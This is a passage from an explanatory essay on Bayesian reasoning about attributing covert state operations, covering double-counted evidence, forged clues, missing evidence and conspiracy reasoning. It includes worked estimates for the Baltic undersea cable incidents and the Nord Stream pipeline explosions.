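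People can also double count evidence less obviously, by interpreting an ambiguous event in light of what they already believe and then treating that interpretation as new support for the belief. Dewitt, Lagnado and Fenton (2018), in *Updating Prior Beliefs Based on Ambiguous Evidence*, tested this on 255 people recruited online. They described two fictional countries that had each tested six missiles, one with a single success and the other with four. Another missile then exploded on the border between them, and nobody could tell who had launched it. The participants had to decide whether to change their estimate of each country's skill.

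There is about an 80% chance that the more successful country launched the missile. But the explosion is a success for whichever country launched it, so both estimates should rise a little, and by similar amounts. In the group that answered no other question about the explosion, only 14% raised both estimates equally. Another 12.5% raised both but raised the more successful country's estimate further, which Dewitt and colleagues interpret as using the prior twice. The most common response, from 35%, was to raise only the more successful country's estimate, as if that country had certainly launched the missile.

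The 12.5% may not have been wrong. If we start by treating every success rate as equally likely, the exact answer for these test records is a rise of about 3.0 percentage points for the stronger country and 2.4 for the weaker one. The 35% were clearly wrong, but not because they misjudged who launched the missile. A group that had to estimate this as a percentage gave an average answer of 78%, which is nearly right. About a third of them then ignored their own doubt and credited the stronger country with the whole success.

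An analyst who counts suspected covert operations as confirmed ones can inflate the base rate without any new evidence. Suppose a state carried out 12 of 20 solved attacks of some kind, or 60%, and ten more are unsolved. If she decides that the state probably carried out each unsolved attack and adds all ten to its total, the rate rises to 22 out of 30, or 73%, and she will use that as the prior for the next attack. If she had counted each unsolved attack as 0.6 of a case, the rate would have stayed at 60%.

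### The ceiling set by deception

If evidence has a 1% chance of being planted or appearing through error when the claim is false, its likelihood ratio can't be above 100. The same is true of a source's statement.

The same ceiling applies to a body of evidence if one forger could have planted all of it. Suppose five clues would certainly appear if a state were guilty, and each would appear by coincidence one time in ten if it were not. Multiplying the five likelihood ratios gives 100,000, which raises a prior of 1% to 99.9%. But if there is also a 1% chance that, if the state is innocent, somebody planted all five to frame it, the combined ratio drops to just under 100 and the probability to about 50%. More clues of the same kind won't help, because the forger could have planted those as well.

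A real forgery of this kind appeared at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. During the opening ceremony, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disabled the organisers' Wi-Fi and website and stopped spectators printing their tickets. Researchers found code in it that resembled the work of several governments' hackers. The most striking clue was a header, a hidden record of the programming tools used to build a file. It exactly matched the header of older malware by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

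An exact match would rarely happen by accident, so an analyst who considered coincidence the only alternative explanation might have given it a likelihood ratio in the thousands. But anyone with a copy of the older malware could have copied its header. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, compared the header with the rest of the file and found that the tools it listed could not have produced that code, so somebody had pasted the header in. In 2020 American prosecutors charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, with the attack and alleged that they had deliberately imitated Lazarus. Russia denies involvement. The forged header doesn't identify the forger, since many groups could have copied it. Even Lazarus could in theory have faked its own signature badly as a double bluff.

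Testing for forgery, as Kaspersky did, can raise the highest possible likelihood ratio. If a test would expose 90% of forgeries and the evidence passes it, a 1% chance of framing becomes 0.1%, and the maximum ratio rises from 100 to 1,000. The maximum also depends on how hard the evidence is to fake and how tempting the accused state is as a scapegoat. Copying a header takes minutes, while obtaining a nerve agent is difficult and dangerous. A forger will usually choose a government that people are already inclined to suspect, so a close resemblance to a notorious state's past work is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

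### When the evidence agrees too well

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show in *Too good to be true* that more evidence can lower the probability of a claim. They considered an identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick out a criminal from a line of people. They assumed, based on experiments with staged crimes, that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and about 13% of the time if he is innocent. They added a 1% chance that the parade is biased, perhaps because the suspect looks conspicuous or the police steer the witnesses towards him. In a biased parade, each witness picks him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty.

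With a prior of 50%, these assumptions give the following results when every witness picks the suspect:

| Number of witnesses | Probability of guilt if no parade is biased | Probability of guilt if 1% are biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 59% |
| 13 | Over 99.99% | 52% |

When witnesses at an identity parade all pick the same suspect, the first three identifications make guilt more likely, and each one after that makes it less likely. Witnesses often fail to recognise a guilty suspect, so in a fair parade all ten would pick him only about once in 700 times. In a biased parade, all ten would pick the suspect about 35% of the time. Ten identifications out of ten are therefore a strong sign of bias, and a biased parade gives no information about guilt. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks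 at five identifications and is lower after ten than after three.

Gunn and colleagues mention a rule with the same effect in ancient Jewish law, under which a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant in a capital case if all of them found him guilty. They also give an example from computing, where the error rate stops falling as a test is repeated. Encryption software needs prime numbers, and it checks them with a test that catches at least 75% of the numbers that aren't prime. Running the test 64 times should make mistakes extremely rare. But if the program sits in ordinary memory for a month, there is a chance of about 3 in 10 trillion that a stray error has made it accept every number. That chance is more than 2⁸⁰ times the error rate expected from the 64 tests alone.

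The result for identity parades depends on two assumptions that may not hold for covert operations. One is that genuine evidence is patchy. Ten laboratories that test the same explosive residue with a reliable method should agree, so their agreement isn't suspicious. But a state that hides its role should leave few traces, so an investigator who finds an army detonator, an agent's passport and a signed order at the scene on the first day has good reason to ask whether they were planted.

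The other assumption is that bias is as common with guilty suspects as with innocent ones, which is why the probability falls back to the prior of 50% and no further. But framing mostly happens to the innocent. In a similar example about where a Roman pot was made, Gunn and colleagues show that if 80% of the contaminated pots come from Britain, the probability of a British origin settles at 80% instead of 50%. By the same reasoning, if the accused state is innocent in 80% of cases of planted evidence, then evidence that is too perfect could push the probability of guilt down towards 20%. Nobody knows the real share, or how often states are framed at all, so these figures are better used as a warning than as a correction.

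### Evidence that never appeared

As with the two inquiries into the coup in Chile, the absence of evidence counts against a claim in proportion to how likely the evidence was to surface by now. If evidence would only ever surface when the claim is true, the calculation is simple:

likelihood ratio of absence = 1 − probability that the evidence would have surfaced by now if the claim were true

| Chance that evidence would have surfaced by now if the claim were true | Probability after finding none, from a prior of 20% |
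|---|---|
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

The more time has passed since a real covert operation, the more likely it is that evidence of it has surfaced. Suppose a certain kind of operation has a 3% chance of coming to light each year. One year without evidence then lowers a 20% prior for state involvement only to 19.5%, while 30 years lowers it to 9% and 50 years to 5%. The absence of evidence therefore counts very little against a claim in the week after an explosion, but much more once the archives have opened and the officials have retired, provided someone has looked.

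Missing evidence can overlap just as reports can. If a government keeps its archive closed, the order, the budget and the report to the minister are all missing for the same reason. Someone who counts their absence as three separate pieces of evidence against state involvement will lower the estimate too far.

### Earl Warren and the missing saboteurs

In February 1942, eleven weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Earl Warren, California's attorney general and later chief justice of the United States, told a congressional committee that Japanese Americans were a danger to the state. In testimony printed in *National Defense Migration*, he called the absence of sabotage in California "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", though many people took it to mean that none was planned. It convinced him that the saboteurs were waiting for a set date, as the attackers at Pearl Harbor had.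 He dismissed as immaterial the failure of the FBI and the military to find any evidence of sabotage or spying (Los Angeles Times, 2021).

In *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning, explains why it is an error to treat a lack of sabotage as evidence of a secret network of saboteurs, or fifth column. A fifth column might hold back for a while, but a lack of sabotage is still no more likely with one than without one, so eleven weeks without sabotage must make a fifth column less probable. Yudkowsky adds that if seeing sabotage would raise the probability of a fifth column, not seeing it must lower that probability, at least slightly. This is because the initial probability is a weighted average of the probabilities after each outcome, so they can't both be higher than it.

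Some of Yudkowsky's readers replied that Warren had more than two possibilities in mind: no planned sabotage, a few lone saboteurs, or a disciplined organisation waiting for a signal. Lone saboteurs would probably have acted by February, so the calm is strong evidence against them but hardly any evidence against the organisation. The table uses invented figures to show how the calm changes the beliefs of two people with different priors.

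| Possibility | Chance of eleven quiet weeks | Doubter's prior | Doubter's posterior | Believer's prior | Believer's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody plans sabotage | 100% | 90% | 97.1% | 2% | 3.7% |
| Lone saboteurs | 10% | 8% | 0.9% | 49% | 9.2% |
| An organisation waiting for a signal | 95% | 2% | 2.0% | 49% | 87.1% |

The believer can coherently say that the calm has convinced him of a timed attack, because his probability for the organisation has risen from 49% to 87%. Yudkowsky is still right that the calm is evidence against there being saboteurs at all, since the believer's combined probability for the two kinds has fallen from 98% to 96.3%. Warren's remark is therefore defensible as a claim about when sabotage would come, but only for someone who was already nearly certain that it would.

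Warren does seem to have been nearly certain. He said anyone who assumed the enemy had no such plans was living in "a fool's paradise". He gave poor reasons for this certainty in his testimony. He had asked district attorneys to map all the land that Japanese people owned or occupied, and found it suspicious that so much of it was near strategic sites. But his list of sites included railways, highways, power lines and water pipes, so most farms in California were probably near one. A congressman asked whether the owners might just have been shrewd investors, and Warren admitted this was possible.

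He also told the committee that about 40 district attorneys and 40 sheriffs had never received a tip about disloyalty from a Japanese resident, which he called "almost unbelievable". If there was little or no disloyalty to report, we should expect a lack of tips. The government later removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. In the 1980s, a federal commission found no documented case of sabotage or espionage by Japanese Americans or Japanese residents there.

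### Claims that absorb every counterexample

Supporters of some accusations respond to each failed prediction by making the alleged plot bigger. If an inquiry finds nothing, they conclude that the investigators are part of the plot, and if journalists agree with the inquiry, that the journalists are too. This reasoning can be coherent, although critics often treat it as a refusal to respond to evidence.

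No claim makes predictions by itself. "The state bombed the building" predicts that an inquiry will find evidence only if we also assume that the inquiry is honest and competent. If it finds nothing, then at least one of the two ideas is wrong, and Bayes' rule divides the blame between them. The philosopher Michael Strevens worked out the formula. If h is the main claim and a is the helping assumption, and together they predicted something that didn't happen, then

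new probability of h = P(h) × (1 − P(a given h)) / (1 − P(h) × P(a given h))

Suppose two people both assume that an inquiry's honesty has nothing to do with whether the state is guilty. The first is 90% sure of the state's guilt and gives the inquiry a 30% chance of being honest. When the inquiry finds nothing, her belief in the state's guilt falls to 86% and her trust in the inquiry falls to 4%. The second starts with a 20% belief in guilt and 90% trust in the inquiry. After the same finding, his belief in guilt falls to 2.4% and his trust to 88%. She will look stubborn to him, even though both used the same rule to update their beliefs.

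Some philosophers conclude that if belief in such theories is irrational, the fault may lie in believers' starting assumptions and their failure to abandon the theory after many disappointments, rather than in how they respond to evidence. They point out that scientists also protect their main theories. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned whether they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Some people who suspected the White House over the 1972 Watergate break-in doubted its denials instead of dropping their suspicion, and President Nixon's own tapes proved them right.

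Strevens calls a case like Neptune a "glorious" rescue and contrasts it with a "desperate" one, in which someone gives up a well-supported assumption to save a weak theory. Newton's theory had a long record of success, and the new planet was something astronomers could look for. Someone who says a bombing inquiry was corrupt can likewise name something to look for, such as a payment to the chairman or a witness statement that disappeared. If repeated searches find nothing, the rescue was probably desperate. It may take years to find out, and early suspicions about Watergate could have looked desperate too.

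Even a very protective believer should lose some confidence each time an inquiry finds nothing. If the woman who began at 90% saw ten inquiries find nothing, and gave each an independent 30% chance of being honest, she would end at 20%. She can avoid this only by assuming that one cover-up controls all ten, in which case the last nine add no evidence and she stays at 86%. That assumption is coherent, but it should have seemed improbable from the start, because controlling ten inquiries takes many more people than planting a bomb, and each additional person could leak the plot.

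The cost of widening a plot is easy to calculate. Suppose the probability that a state carried out a bombing is 20%. If it did, there is a 30% chance that it also controlled the prosecutors, a 10% chance that it then controlled the press as well, and a 5% chance that it could also silence foreign intelligence services. The probability of the whole plot is

20% × 30% × 10% × 5% = 0.03%

If all three groups would otherwise have exposed the bombing, and none of them has, then this wide plot is the only version of the accusation left. Its probability is now about 0.04%. Anyone who still gives it a probability near the original 20% has made an arithmetic mistake, however well the plot explains the silence.

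## Worked case: broken cables in the Baltic Sea

Between October 2023 and the end of 2025, five ships dragged anchors along the floor of the Baltic Sea and damaged cables or a gas pipeline. Politicians have often blamed Russia, which denies any involvement. Accident is the main rival explanation, and it deserves a high prior because ships accidentally break undersea cables every week.

### How often cables break

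The International Cable Protection Committee, the cable industry's main association, estimates that the world's undersea cables suffer 150 to 200 faults a year. It attributes 70% to 80% of them, or about 105 to 160 a year, to fishing gear and anchors. Most of the rest result from earthquakes, underwater landslides, wear against rocks or failed equipment. Known sabotage makes up a tiny share. The true share is probably a little higher, since a crew that cuts a cable on purpose can say the anchor slipped, and the break is then recorded as an accident.

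The Baltic is shallow and crowded, so a loose anchor easily reaches the bottom and soon hits a cable. From 2022 through 2025, the five ships damaged 13 cables and one pipeline there, or about three cables a year. This count excludes the explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream pipelines in 2022, because they could not have been accidental. The Baltic rate before 2022 is much less certain, because cable owners often kept faults confidential and the police had little reason to trace each one to a ship.

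### Four ships without a conviction

On 8 October 2023 the Hong Kong-flagged container ship *Newnew Polar Bear* tore open the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia. It also damaged three telecommunications cables, one of them Russian. Chinese authorities later accepted that the ship had done it but blamed a storm. Hong Kong prosecutors charged the captain with criminal damage in 2025.

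In November 2024 the Chinese bulk carrier *Yi Peng 3* cut two cables, one between Sweden and Lithuania and one between Finland and Germany. Swedish accident investigators visited the ship under Chinese supervision and could not determine whether the crew had released the anchor on purpose. In January 2025 the Bulgarian-owned bulk carrier *Vezhen* damaged a cable between Latvia and Sweden. Within about a week a Swedish prosecutor ruled out sabotage and blamed bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship.

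The tanker *Eagle S* did the most damage. The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court* describes it as part of the "shadow fleet", mostly old tankers that carry Russian oil despite Western sanctions. On 25 December 2024 the ship dragged its anchor for at least 90 km and damaged a power cable and four telecommunications cables between Finland and Estonia. After the first fault, the Finnish Coast Guard called the ship and the crew replied that the anchors were secure, but the other four cables then failed.

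Finland charged the captain and two officers with neglecting their duties despite knowing that the anchor equipment was in poor condition, according to Helsinki District Court's *Käräjäoikeuden ratkaisu Eagle S -alukseen liittyvässä rikosasiassa* (2025), the official notice of the judgment. Prosecutors never alleged that the men had meant to break the cables. The court found that the anchor fell because its securing mechanism broke, and it classed the event as an incident of navigation. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the ship's flag state or the officers' own countries can prosecute such incidents, so the court dismissed the charge.

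An appeal court overturned that decision in 2026. The CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments, summarises the ruling as accepting that an anchor could fall by accident but rejecting that explanation for the crew's alleged conduct afterwards. The crew allegedly gave the authorities false information and kept dragging the anchor for more than three hours. According to the summary, at least the last four cables would not have been damaged if the crew had stopped when the authorities called. The court was deciding only whether Finland could try the officers, not whether they were guilty. The officers have since left Finland, and The Maritime Executive considers a trial unlikely.

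### The *Fitburg* verdict

Finland seized the cargo ship *Fitburg* on 31 December 2025 as it sailed from St Petersburg to Israel. On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court jailed its Russian captain, Andrei Maksimenko, for three years and six months, and its Azerbaijani boatswain, Vusal Majidov, for two years and ten months. According to gCaptain's *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the court said both men had acted intentionally. It ordered them to pay about €1.9 million in damages. Both men deny wrongdoing.

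Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) gives the findings in more detail. The ship dragged its anchor chain and the shank of the anchor along the seabed for about 130 km, crossing nine cables and a gas pipeline and damaging two telecommunications cables. The anchor's locking mechanism worked, and the anchor was up when the ship left port. The crew raised it again only after the Finnish authorities noticed it dragging and told them. By then, the boatswain had helped keep the ship moving for about two hours after the first call. The court concluded that the purpose was to do society as much damage as possible, and that only chance had limited the harm.

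How the anchor got into the water is less clear. Prosecutors did not claim that the captain ordered anyone to lower it or that the boatswain helped. Demokraatti reports a finding that somebody lowered it before the ship left Russian waters, but Perälä (2026), in *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta Suomenlahden kaapelirikoista*, reports that it "dropped or was lowered". If Perälä's wording is right, the court did not rule out that the drag began by accident and the two men then chose to continue it.

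None of the reported findings is about a state. The court convicted two individuals, and the reports mention no order, payment or message from the Russian government. The anchor went down in Russian waters, but this is weak evidence of Russian state involvement, because every ship leaving St Petersburg has to cross those waters.

The verdict isn't final. RIA Novosti's *Осужденный в Финляндии российский капитан Fitburg подал апелляцию* (7 December 2026) quoted the captain's lawyer as saying that the defendants and the shipping company had appealed. He had said earlier that the appeal could take a year. The Russian embassy says the trial violated the law of the sea and could hardly have been impartial, given what it calls anti-Russian hysteria in Finland.

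Few other verdicts exist for comparison. Kimmo Nuotio, a professor of criminal law, points out in Demokraatti's *Professori Fitburg-laivan käräjöinnistä* (2026) that criminal cases over broken cables have rarely reached national courts. The existing verdicts may also be a biased sample. The district court said it could try the *Fitburg* case because the crimes were intentional and their effects appeared in Finland, whereas it had dismissed the *Eagle S* case as an incident of navigation. If Finnish courts keep to that distinction, they will convict people for deliberate damage but dismiss cases of carelessness. Counting only convictions would then make nearly every break look deliberate.

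### What officials have said about Russia

Many Western leaders and experts have described the suspected sabotage as part of a Russian "hybrid war", according to The Moscow Times (2025). After the *Yi Peng 3* incident, Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said that nobody believed the cables had broken by accident. Meduza's *Finnish court sentences Russian captain to 3.5 years* (2026) reports that, according to Western officials, the Russian military tried in 2026 to test technology for disabling undersea cables in the Atlantic. It also cites a reported CIA warning to Poland that Russia could damage cables between Europe and the United States.

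Other officials have thought accidents more likely. In January 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that American and European intelligence services increasingly believed poorly trained crews on badly maintained ships had caused the recent breaks. The officials cited intercepted communications and other secret evidence, and said they had found no sign that Russia directed the ships.

The *Post*'s sources were anonymous, but their story is stronger evidence than most briefings because their governments are hostile to Russia and would gain from blaming it. Those governments may also have wanted to avoid a confrontation, which weakens the evidence. A likelihood ratio of perhaps 1/3 for Russian direction seems fair for the ships the sources were discussing, but it shouldn't apply to *Fitburg*, which dragged its anchor almost a year later. The reports of new technology and a CIA warning concern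 what Russia could do, so they add little about what *Fitburg*'s crew did. If Russia is developing special equipment for cutting cables, it may have less need for cargo ships that a coast guard can follow and seize.

### The estimate in two steps

A state can order a cable break only if somebody then breaks the cable deliberately, so we can split the claim in two:

P(state ordered it) = P(deliberate) × P(state ordered it, if deliberate)

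Here "ordered" means the state at least directed the act. "Deliberate" means the crew intended the damage, even if the anchor first fell by accident.

We start with the *Fitburg* case as it looked on the day of the seizure. The figures in the first two columns are judgments, since nobody has counted how many cable breaks were deliberate.

| Reference class | Deliberate | State ordered it, if deliberate | State ordered it |
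|---|---|---|---|
| All cable faults | 0.5% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Baltic faults since 2022 | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| Long anchor drags by ships leaving Russian ports | 12.5% | 50% | 6% |

For all cable faults, 0.5% is roughly one deliberate break a year. Thieves and vandals cause some of those, which is why the figure in the second column is only 20%. The Baltic figures are higher because the countries around that sea support Ukraine and nearly all belong to NATO, which gives Russia a strong motive there.

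We get the 12.5% for long anchor drags by adding imaginary cases to the real ones. A crew is less likely to overlook a long drag than a short one, so we assume that 15% of long drags are deliberate and give that guess the weight of ten cases. Before *Fitburg*, investigators had found an accidental cause for *Vezhen* and for the fall of the anchor on *Eagle S*, while the cases of the other two ships were unsolved. If we count *Vezhen*'s drag as long, the estimate is (0 + 10 × 0.15) / (2 + 10), or 12.5%.

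All five ships had come from Russian ports, but this raises the estimate less than it might seem to, because many of the ships that cross these cables do too. St Petersburg and Ust-Luga are at the eastern end of the Gulf of Finland, and ships leaving them must sail over the cables between Finland and Estonia. If 70% of the large ships crossing Baltic cables had come from Russian ports, five ships picked at random would all have come from them about 17% of the time. The likelihood ratio from this evidence would then be at most about 1.4 for any one ship.

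People also chose this reference class after seeing the incidents. But how long a ship dragged its anchor is at least relevant to whether the crew knew about it, and whether the ship used Russian ports is relevant to whether Russia could have reached the crew.

We next account for the verdict. Suppose that once Finland has seized a ship, a court would find intent in 60% of deliberate cases and 2% of accidents, so a finding of intent has a likelihood ratio of 30. Suppose also that if the crew acted on a state's orders, the investigation had a 30% chance of producing public evidence of those orders. No such evidence has appeared, so we multiply the odds in the second step by 0.7.

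| Reference class | Deliberate | State ordered it, if deliberate | State ordered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cable faults | 13% | 15% | 2% |
| Baltic faults since 2022 | 61% | 32% | 19% |
| Long anchor drags by ships leaving Russian ports | 81% | 41% | 33% |

The first row is the least useful for *Fitburg*. It leaves deliberate damage improbable even after a court has found that it occurred, and its second step still allows for cable thieves, who don't drag anchors for 130 km. The third row fits the case best, although a ratio of 30 is a little high because the court relied partly on the length of the drag, which the class already takes into account. Lowering the ratio to 20 would reduce the final figure from 33% to 31%.

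The second step matters more, and there is hardly any base rate for it, because no court has traced a break of this kind to a government's order. In the third row, we started with a 50% chance that a state ordered the break if it was deliberate. A reader who thinks a captain has no private reason to drag an anchor for hours and risk prison might start at 90%, which raises the final estimate from 33% to 70%. Another might think the crew found the anchor down and decided not to lose time, or that they disliked Finland and acted on their own. Starting at 20% for those reasons lowers the estimate to 12%.

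The court found that the purpose of the act was to save time, which supports the first reader's view because saving time is not an attempt to harm society. The owner's background is weaker evidence. The Maritime Executive's *Finland Prosecutes Captain and Bosun in Anchor Dragging Incident* describes him as a Turkish businessman with links to Russia, but many people whose ships call at Russian ports probably have such links.

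The appeal could change the first step. If the higher court decides that the men didn't intend the damage, most of the evidence for a deliberate break disappears. If it rules only that Finland had no jurisdiction, the evidence about the lock and the two hours of dragging will be as strong as before. A second conviction would raise the estimate only slightly, because the appeal judges will consider much of the same evidence.

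For the next long drag by a ship from a Russian port, *Fitburg* counts as a past case, which raises the chance that the drag is deliberate from 12.5% to (1 + 1.5) / (3 + 10), or 19%. If we keep the original 50% for the second step, the chance that a state ordered it is about 10%. If we also counted *Eagle S* as deliberate, because its crew went on after the warning, these figures would be 27% and 13%.

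### Whether five drags are too many for chance

Many people suspect sabotage because there have been so many incidents since 2022. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of a given number of independent events when we know the average. If we expect m drags in a period, the chance of five or more is

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6 + m⁴/24)

The period from 2022 to 2025 is four years, and the result depends heavily on the uncertain rate before 2022.

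| Damaging drags before 2022 | Expected in four years | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| One every four years | 1 | 0.4% |
| One every two years | 2 | 5% |
| One a year | 4 | 37% |

Five incidents in four years is not unusual if ships used to damage Baltic cables in this way once a year, but if it happened only once every four years, the rate has almost certainly risen. We would therefore learn more from better records of old cable faults than from further argument about the recent ones.

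This test assumes independent events, so it would be wrong to run it on the 13 cables, five of which *Eagle S* damaged with one anchor. Suppose there used to be one drag a year and each broke one cable. The probability of at least 13 broken cables in four years would then be about 0.03%, which would overstate the evidence that something has changed.

People can also exaggerate how unusual a cluster is by choosing its dates afterwards. *Yi Peng 3*, *Eagle S* and *Vezhen* all damaged cables within ten weeks in the winter of 2024–25. If anchor drags average one a year, the chance of three or more in a particular ten-week period is about 0.1%, but the chance of three or more in some ten-week period over four years is about 6%. Storms raise that chance further because they make accidents bunch together in winter, and all five drags took place between October and January.

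Even a real rise in the rate has several possible causes. One is a Russian campaign. Another is that sanctions have put more old and badly maintained ships on Russian routes, although that explanation fits *Eagle S* better than the other ships. The authorities have also been watching cables much more closely, so they may now find that a ship caused a break they would once have treated as an ordinary fault.

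Suppose the chance of seeing a cluster like this is 60% if Russia is running a campaign, 40% if ships have merely become less safe, and 5% if nothing has changed. The cluster then has a likelihood ratio of 12 for a campaign against no change, but only 1.5 for a campaign against less safe ships. Anyone who took their prior from the Baltic class shouldn't apply either ratio, because that 5% prior already allows for the years since 2022 being unusual.

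## Worked case: the Nord Stream explosions

On 26 September 2022, explosions tore open three of the four Nord Stream 1 and 2 pipes, which Gazprom, Russia's state gas company, and its partners had laid under the Baltic Sea to Germany. Nobody claimed responsibility. Bombs on a pipe are sabotage, unlike some cable damage, which ships can cause by accidentally dragging their anchors. The only question is who was responsible. Suspicion first fell on Russia, and German prosecutors now blame Ukraine.

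Serhii Kuznetsov, a former Ukrainian officer, has been on trial in Hamburg since 14 October 2026. Prosecutors say he led a team that acted "on the orders of state authorities in Ukraine" (Ford, 2026, *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors*). He and the Ukrainian government deny involvement. The court has not reached a verdict.

### Five suspects and their priors

With several suspects, we estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if each suspect were responsible:

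new probability of a suspect = (old probability × chance of the evidence if that suspect did it) / (sum of the same products for all suspects)

The probabilities always add up to 100%, so evidence against one suspect raises all the others.

Here, a state is responsible if someone with authority in its government or armed forces at least directed the attack. Ukrainians acting without orders count as a non-state group. The probabilities are illustrative because nobody has counted the past cases.

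| Suspect | Prior | Past cases that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 45% | Unclaimed sabotage in Europe, such as the 2014 explosions at Czech arms depots, which the Czech government blames on Russian military intelligence |
| Ukraine | 20% | Wartime attacks on an enemy's exports, such as those by Iran and Iraq on each other's oil tankers in the 1980s |
| United States | 15% | American sabotage of energy supplies, such as the 1983 attack on an underwater oil pipeline in Nicaragua |
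| Another state | 5% | Sabotage in a friendly country, such as France's sinking of the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand in 1985 |
| Non-state group | 15% | Attacks on pipelines in general, most of them by militants |

A prior based on all pipeline attacks would favour a non-state group, because militants have blown up pipelines many times in Iraq, Nigeria and Colombia. But those pipelines were mostly on land, and Nord Stream lay 70 to 80 metres underwater. A prior based on wartime attacks on exports would favour Ukraine, because the exporter's enemy is usually responsible, but Ukraine had no warships in the Baltic. Russia's prior could also be lower than 45%, since states rarely destroy their own companies' property.

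These classes already reflect motive. Ukraine wanted to cut Russia's income, the United States had opposed Nord Stream 2 for years, and Russia was using gas to pressure Europe.

### Autumn 2022

Within days, Denmark and Sweden told the UN Security Council that the blasts were probably equivalent to several hundred kilograms of explosives. Placing that much seemed to require a ship or a submarine, which made Ukraine less likely to be responsible and a non-state group much less likely. Our estimate of the probability that Russia was responsible rises to 58%, and our estimate for Ukraine falls to 13%.

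It was therefore reasonable to call Russia the most likely suspect, as the former CIA director John Brennan did, but not to be certain. The day after the explosions, Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, called them a terrorist attack planned by Russia. Vladimir Putin blamed "the Anglo-Saxons" that week, and the Polish politician Radosław Sikorski posted a photograph of the escaping gas with the words "Thank you, USA". None of them offered evidence beyond motive or reputation.

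Many people who blamed Washington cited President Biden's promise in February 2022 to "bring an end" to Nord Stream 2 if Russia invaded Ukraine. The remark is evidence of motive, which the prior already includes. It could also be explained without sabotage, since Germany suspended approval of the pipeline two weeks later.

Russia had less need to destroy the pipelines than its accusers suggested. It had already stopped sending gas through Nord Stream 1 and could have kept it off without damaging the pipelines. But the damage might have helped Gazprom argue that it owed its customers no compensation.

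In December 2022 *The Washington Post* interviewed 23 diplomatic and intelligence officials in nine countries. Several said there was no evidence that Russia was behind the attack, and some now doubted that it was, though others still considered it a prime suspect. These governments were hostile to Russia and had been investigating for three months, so their failure to find such evidence counts against Russian responsibility. We assume that such a report was two and a half times as likely if Ukraine was responsible as if Russia was. We use a smaller ratio for the United States, because guilty American officials would have had a reason to let people go on suspecting Russia.

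Russia's probability now falls to 40%. Ukraine's rises from 13% to 22%, although the officials had given the public no new evidence against Ukraine.

### Hersh, the yacht and a leaked warning

In February 2023 the American journalist Seymour Hersh wrote that US Navy divers had planted the bombs during a NATO exercise in June 2022, and that a Norwegian plane had dropped a sonar buoy to set them off. The White House called the story false. Hersh had exposed the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, but for this story he relied on one unnamed source, and nobody has produced documents or a second witness to confirm it. Giving the story a likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the probability that the United States was responsible from 20% to 27%. Anyone whom the story made nearly certain was relying on Hersh's reputation or that of the United States.

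A month later *The New York Times* reported that American officials had seen intelligence pointing to a pro-Ukrainian group. German media reported the same day that investigators had identified a yacht whose crew had used false passports, and had found traces of explosives on a table in its cabin. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, warned that somebody might have staged the trail to frame Ukraine. We therefore set the likelihood ratio for Ukraine against Russia at only 4, which still makes Ukraine the leading suspect, at 45%.

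The reports gave equal support to the hypothesis that a group of Ukrainians acted on their own. In April 2023 the Swedish prosecutor Mats Ljungqvist said his main scenario was the direct or indirect involvement of a state. His view lowers the probability that a non-state group was responsible, but because he didn't say which state, it leaves the odds between the states unchanged.

In June 2023 *The Washington Post* reported on leaked American documents about a warning the CIA had received from a European intelligence service a year earlier. The service had said that a small team of Ukrainian divers, reporting to the commander of the armed forces, planned to attack Nord Stream using a rented boat and false identities. Nobody could have invented this warning afterwards to fit the yacht. But intelligence services hear about many plots that never happen, and the officials behind the March story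 may have relied partly on the same warning. We give it a ratio of 5 for Ukraine against Russia, which raises Ukraine's probability to 80%.

If the *Post*'s report of the warning is accurate, the CIA knew of a plan three months before the explosions. That makes some American foreknowledge very likely but gives almost no support to Hersh's claim that Americans carried out the attack.

### The evidence in the German case

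Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in February 2024 without charging anyone, leaving only Germany's open. In August 2024, Novaya Gazeta Europe (2024) reported on a German arrest warrant for a Ukrainian diving instructor. In April 2025, the German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2025), wrote that nobody had yet proved any theory about who was responsible. Italian police arrested Kuznetsov in August 2025.

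The most detailed public account of the evidence is the BGH's *StB 60/25* (2025), a decision in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to release him from custody. The standard was strong suspicion, which is lower than the standard for a conviction. The court relied on these findings about the yacht, the *Andromeda*:

- A middleman rented it for other people with forged papers, and asked for a boat without the radio system that broadcasts a vessel's position.
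- Up to seven people were aboard. When Polish border guards checked them in port, they showed forged Bulgarian identity cards.
- Witnesses saw the boat near Bornholm, the Danish island closest to the explosions, and saw diving equipment come ashore afterwards.
- Investigators found RDX and HMX, two explosives used almost only by armed forces, both on metal from the pipelines and below deck on the yacht. Nobody had rented the boat in between.

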